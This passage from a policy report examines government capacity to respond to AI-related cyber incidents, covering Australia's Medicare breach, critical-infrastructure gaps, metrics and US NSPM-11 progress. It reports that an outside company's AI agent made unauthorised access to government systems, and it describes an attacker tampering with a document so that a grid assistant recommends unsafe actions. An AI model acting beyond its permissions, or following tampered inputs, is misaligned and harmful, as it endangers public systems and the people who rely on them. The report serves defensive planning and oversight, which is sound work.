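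Staff had more trouble recognising that a minor technical incident could be politically important. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for this new kind of incident. Uncertainty about whether the incident was of a new kind delayed discussion of its wider implications. An agency can avoid this delay by requiring staff to report any unauthorised act by an AI agent to the national coordinator the same day, however little damage it did.

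### From first sign to recovery

The Medicare case suggests the following procedure for an incident involving an outside company's AI agent:

1. **Receive the report.** The developer phones a security centre that is open all night and follows up in writing. The duty officer assigns the case to a named person within an hour.
2. **Preserve evidence and contain the threat.** The agency's security chief can disconnect the system without asking permission, unless people's safety depends on it. Staff copy the logs before they change anything.
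3. **Tell others.** The security chief informs the national cyber coordinator, the government's AI testers and the minister's office on the first day, even if much is still uncertain. The coordinator warns other agencies that use the same software.
4. **Investigate.** Analysts match the company's records with their own and work out what the agent saw and changed.
5. **Decide.** The agency head decides when to restore the service. Ministers decide what to tell the public and how to deal with the company, while police or regulators consider whether it broke the law.
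6. **Recover.** Programmers repair and retest the flaw, and rebuild the server from a clean copy. Analysts watch the system closely for several weeks.

The investigation depends on logs from both the agency and OpenAI, so the agency must keep its own for long enough. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. An agency that deletes logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account of the breach, while one that keeps them for 90 days would have had a week to save them.

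Thapa and colleagues recommend treating a model's instructions, outputs, data sources and tool permissions as evidence. An agency should ask the company for at least these records:

| Record | What it can show | Who can interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| The task, instructions and safeguards given to the agent | Whether anyone asked it to break in, and what should have stopped it | A model evaluator |
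| Every command it ran, with times and results | What it did, and in what order | An incident investigator and an AI engineer |
| The network addresses and accounts it used | Which entries in the agency's own logs belong to the agent | A network analyst |
| The data it obtained, and every later copy | What leaked, and whether any of it entered a training set | The data's owner and a forensics specialist |
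| A search of other runs by the same and similar models | Whether the agent reached other systems | The company's engineers, with a government evaluator checking the method |

Three Australian government systems other than Medicare may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. An agency should ask for original records as well as the company's summary, because OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to personal data is only as reliable as the search behind it. If an agency has no evaluator who can check the company's account, it will need experts on standby who do not work for the developer.

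### What Australia has changed

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Companies would face "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). New laws may follow from 2027. OpenAI has also set up an Australian team to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

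Most of this is still a plan. The reviewers asked the Australian government to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, but no reporting rule or start date exists, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). For now, the government depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily. The rule will need a threshold, because a company that runs billions of tests could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Unauthorised access to someone else's system would be a reasonable threshold.

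The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The offence could encourage companies to monitor their agents from the start, but it could also discourage them from searching old records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Lower penalties for companies that promptly report what they find would reduce that risk.

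The reviewers recommend building expertise by exchanging staff with frontier AI companies and encouraging them to do safety research in Australia. Exchanges would help officials understand AI agents' records, but would raise the same conflicts of interest as other company secondments. The review was not fully independent. Bot Mutiny reports that the prime minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose own response the review was examining.

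### Response gaps in critical infrastructure

Services Australia could have taken a statistics website offline with little harm. Power grids, water plants and hospitals have to keep running during an incident, and Thapa and colleagues found several gaps in their ability to respond:

- **Staff.** Security teams often lack people who can tell when someone has manipulated an AI system, interpret its outputs or trace the suppliers it depends on.
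- **Tools.** Inventories of AI components and response plans for AI incidents are still immature. An operator may not know which of its systems use a model that someone has tampered with.
- **Rules.** Legal duties overlap and leave it unclear who is accountable. During an incident, the operator and the supplier may each expect the other to shut down a faulty model.
- **Pace.** Attackers can adopt a new model at once, while operators must wait for procurement and internal approval.

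Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the advice, which strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software then reuses the false information, which slows the recovery. To respond, staff must know which document caused the error, which other systems used it and how to run the grid without the assistant.

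The review cannot show how common these gaps are. Only 35 of its sources dealt with the capacity to respond, compared with 157 on new methods of attack and defence. The researchers caution that these counts reflect what people have published, not how often incidents occur. Their main search also ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Operators can learn more about their own gaps by running exercises. A water utility could switch off its AI tools during a planned drill and time how long staff take to restore safe manual control. If they need three hours but the storage tanks can supply the town for only two, the utility needs a faster procedure or more storage.

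## Measuring whether the capacity exists

A water utility can find out how quickly its staff can restore manual control by timing them, but not by counting software licences. Agencies often use such counts mainly because they already have them. Suppose an agency has bought 10,000 licences for a model. Its records show that 6,000 people have logged in at least once and 1,500 did so last week. A survey finds that 300 used the model for work their office would otherwise have done more slowly or not at all. Only the survey result reveals much about capacity, and the agency cannot get it from bills or login records.

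Headcounts have the same weakness. By mid-November 2026 the US Tech Force had brought in about 500 engineers (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), half the number its director hoped to recruit by the end of the year. That figure does not show how many of them have working accounts or have fixed anything. In June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Government Executive, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), but that number measures access to Mythos. The number of flaws those organisations repair would be a better measure of their capacity.

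### What the federal inventories count

Most US federal civilian agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzes the lists for 2023 to 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses of AI | 710 | About 2,130 | More than 3,600 |
| Share from the five agencies with the most | 65.5% | 51.7% | 52.5% |

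Some of the growth is probably real, but OMB also clarified its reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025, and the number of agencies that submitted a list rose from 21 to 41 over the two years. NASA and the departments of health, veterans affairs, energy and justice listed the most uses in 2025. Large agencies averaged 211 uses, while small agencies averaged five.

Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R as uses, occasionally more than once, and that others had listed one tool separately for several offices. Many entries have no permanent identification number, so it is hard to tell whether a pilot listed one year was in operation the next. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the same share applies to the whole list, about 1,500 of the 3,600 uses were in operation.

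The lists also contain little information about who could keep those systems running. Contractors had helped build 72% of the fully operational systems for which agencies reported who did the work. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

Agencies can change some of the numbers by relabeling an AI use. They must describe the testing and monitoring of any "high-impact" use, which broadly means one where the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision. In 2025 they removed this label from 32 uses that had carried an earlier version of it, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of these uses, their stated reason was that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the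 same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Even among the systems in operation that were labeled high-impact, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about managing risk.

For national security, the most serious problem is that the inventories don't have to cover the Defense Department, certain intelligence agencies, or other agencies' national security uses. By Vaintrob's figures, the Defense Department has most of the federal AI contracts, so the inventories probably miss most of the spending. The fivefold rise since 2023 is no evidence of whether the NSA or Central Command can use a frontier model well.

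### Six better measures

A useful measure follows a task from a clear starting point to a result that someone outside the team can check.

| Measure | Definition | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in using a new model | Days from a model's public release until staff do real work with it on a particular classified network | The developer's announcement and the network's logs |
| Share of AI findings confirmed | Real, distinct flaws as a share of the reports that analysts checked | The analysts' case records |
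| Repair time | Median days from confirming a flaw to installing the fix on every affected system | Case records, and a scan to confirm that the fix is there |
| Time to put an outside expert to work | Days from an office's request until an expert with a clearance starts on the secret evidence | The dated request and the expert's first login |
| Time to restore a task | Hours from losing a model until its replacement passes the same tests | A drill in which someone switches the model off |
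| Exercise results | Share of unannounced exercises in which the team finishes the job within a set time | Reports from outside observers |

An agency can make every one of these numbers look better without improving.

An agency could shorten its measured delay in using a new model by having one technician ask the model a single question and then declaring it in use. It could also skip the security checks. In a case unrelated to AI, the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that senior managers at the federal personnel office had overridden security and privacy controls when they rolled out a government-wide email system. The measured delay should therefore end only when, say, 20 ordinary users have each finished a real task, and the agency should list the tests it ran beforehand. It should also name the network, which the Pentagon's four-day claim about Gemini did not.

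For a model under managed access, an agency's wait should be counted from when the first outside customer gets the model, rather than from public release. Counting from public release would mean that CISA's nine-week wait for Mythos Preview was not a delay.

An agency can raise the share of findings confirmed by telling the model to report only what it is nearly sure of, but the model may then report fewer real flaws. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws and 60 are real. With stricter instructions it reports 20, of which 19 are real, so the share confirmed rises from 60% to 95%, but the model no longer reports 41 of the real flaws. The agency could detect this loss by planting known flaws in a copy of the code, as in the benefits website example. If analysts can check only some of the reports, they should choose them at random, because otherwise they can raise the share by picking the easy ones.

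Repair time is especially easy to misread because unfixed flaws don't have one. Suppose an agency confirms 100 flaws on 1 January, fixes the 40 easiest within five days and has fixed none of the others by the end of March. The median repair time is at most five days for the completed repairs but more than 89 days for all 100 flaws, since over half are still open. The agency should report the share of flaws still open after three, 30 and 90 days. It should also record when the model first reported each flaw, because a team could otherwise shorten its measured repair time by delaying confirmation.

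An agency can appear to bring in experts quickly by counting from a late start date. In the earlier power grid example, the unprepared agency needed at least 231 days to put its evaluator to work, but it would have reported three weeks if it had counted from the day the clearance arrived. An agency can also shorten its reported times by leaving out candidates who gave up, or by requesting only people who already have clearances. Its figures should include every request, with separate results for people who needed a new clearance.

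The easiest way for an agency to cheat on a drill that tests whether it can restore a task is to accept worse work. If the lost model got 85% of the test cases right and the replacement gets 70%, the agency has not restored the task, though staff may be busy again. The agency could also choose a simple task, or warn the team so that someone can renew an expired password the day before. An outsider should choose the task and the day, and the original model should be ready to return if a real emergency interrupts the drill.

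Unannounced exercises also give misleading results if teams are warned in advance, if the best team is the one tested, or if the scenario is one that everyone remembers. Even when agencies avoid these problems, they need many exercises to estimate a failure rate. If a team passes all of four independent exercises, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the same 95% confidence level used for model tests. If it passes all of 20, the upper bound is 14%. Most agencies cannot stage 20 large exercises a year, but they could run small ones much more often, such as phoning reservists at random or switching off a model for an hour.

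Managers should read these numbers together because improving one can worsen another. An agency that cuts its testing will get new models into use sooner, but its analysts may then confirm fewer of the findings.

None of the six shows whether intelligence reports have become more accurate. To find out, an agency could wait a year, choose 200 assessments whose outcomes it now knows, and have experts grade them without telling them which ones analysts wrote with a model's help. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups covered equally difficult questions, which the agency could arrange by choosing at random which new questions analysts answer with the model.

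### What NSPM-11 has produced

The same scepticism can be applied to official plans, such as the orders the White House gave in NSPM-11, whose last deadlines passed on 3 October. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that public evidence does not establish whether an order was carried out, so an unconfirmed order may still have met its deadline.

| Item | Who owes it | Due | The least that would comply | Public status in early December | Better evidence of capacity |
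|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing roadmap | The president's science adviser and the head of OMB | 3 September | A written plan | Unconfirmed | Working servers on each network at the busiest hour |
| Procurement changes | The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October | Revised procedures | Unconfirmed | A shorter delay in using new models |
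| Talent reserve | OPM | 3 October | A start on setting it up | No public evidence of any members | Experts who report for work in a drill |
| Training curriculum | The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon | 3 October | A course in use | Unconfirmed | Better results than colleagues who have not taken it |
| Testing methods | The NSA, for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Methods submitted for White House review | Unconfirmed, and possibly classified | Two teams that test one model and get similar results |
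| Security strategy | The Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and the NSA | 3 October | A strategy and guidance submitted for White House review | Unconfirmed | Agencies that pass an outside check of their AI systems |

The officials responsible for the curriculum must "develop and implement" it, so a syllabus that nobody has taught would not comply. In *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, the advocacy group ARI interprets the order for a talent reserve as recognising that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI experts it would need in a crisis. If so, the number who can report within two days matters more than the number who sign up. The 500 Tech Force engineers do not count towards the reserve, because they already have full-time government jobs.

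Outsiders have the best chance of checking the security strategy, because the White House expects to publish it after review. The strategy is supposed to set basic security practices for AI across the national security agencies. If the testing methods stay secret, nobody without a clearance will be able to tell whether they are rigorous or even exist. The strategy may also take time to agree, since the officials responsible for it must coordinate with three other departments, including the Treasury, which is relatively new to AI work. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that there is little public information about which Treasury offices will lead or what capacity they have.

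The government has published some related rules. On 31 August the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on developing software with AI's help, which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The guidance could help programmers write fixes, but it does not show that the department can buy a new model faster. In June the president signed a companion memorandum on the security of national security systems, which made the NSA's director their national manager. Those systems must now generally meet or exceed civilian cybersecurity standards (HSToday, *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*). The security strategy can build on these standards, but they may not cover problems specific to AI, such as poisoned training data.

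Five other items fell due. Two concerned cooperation and were due by 3 October. Agencies were to form partnerships with AI companies to protect models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. They were also to start exchanging data and models between secure networks. Both may involve secret work, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence about progress.

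The other three were due on 3 September. One is a classified annex to NSPM-11, which outsiders cannot check. Another is an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and there appears to be no public report that it has been issued. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover drones, missiles, and also software that combines sensor data and selects targets. An update that left out that software would still have a large gap, even if it met the deadline.

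The last is a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which OMB must produce jointly with the Committee on National Security Systems, the body that sets security rules for those systems. It also appears to be unpublished. It could do the most for measurement, because it must include reporting requirements and should follow the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. The committee could copy the flawed civilian inventory, or it could ask for repair times and the results of drills. It can require agencies that own or run these systems to provide this information, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires them to comply with the committee's directives.

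Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is jointly responsible for delivering the curriculum, the testing methods, the security strategy and some of the procurement changes. In early October he also took over the White House's AI portfolio and a new task force on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report, so its report should be due in early February 2027. Clayton could use it to say which of the NSPM-11 items exist, even if their contents remain secret.

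### What auditors have found

Auditors with clearances can check material that is closed to the public, and they often find problems that a count would miss. In November 2025, GAO, the US congressional audit office, reported on how ten parts of the Defense Department handled the risks from publicly available online information about the military. Nine had training materials that did not consistently cover those risks in every relevant area of security. Eight had not assessed the threats in all four required areas, and most had concentrated on just one. Any of them could truthfully have said that it had training materials, so the auditors learned more by reading them.

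That audit was not about AI. Another GAO report, described by Brookings, was about AI but not defence. It found that OMB's guidance for agencies did not fully address privacy risks, including risks to sensitive data. The Australian evidence is just as indirect, because the critical 2024 audit of Services Australia and the later review of the Medicare breach concerned cyber incidents in civilian government. None of this measured how ready either country's armed forces are to use AI.

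Auditors of defence AI could start by choosing, say, 20 systems at random from an agency's secret records and watching the ordinary users of each do a real task. They could then switch off the model behind five of the systems and time the recovery. For each flaw that the agency had recorded as fixed, they could repeat the original attack on a copy of the system.

Security agencies have good reason not to publish all the results. An attacker who knew an agency's exact repair time, for example, could estimate how long a newly discovered flaw would stay useful. But the auditors could give the full figures to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees, and tell the public how many of the 20 systems worked and whether the agency had met its own targets.
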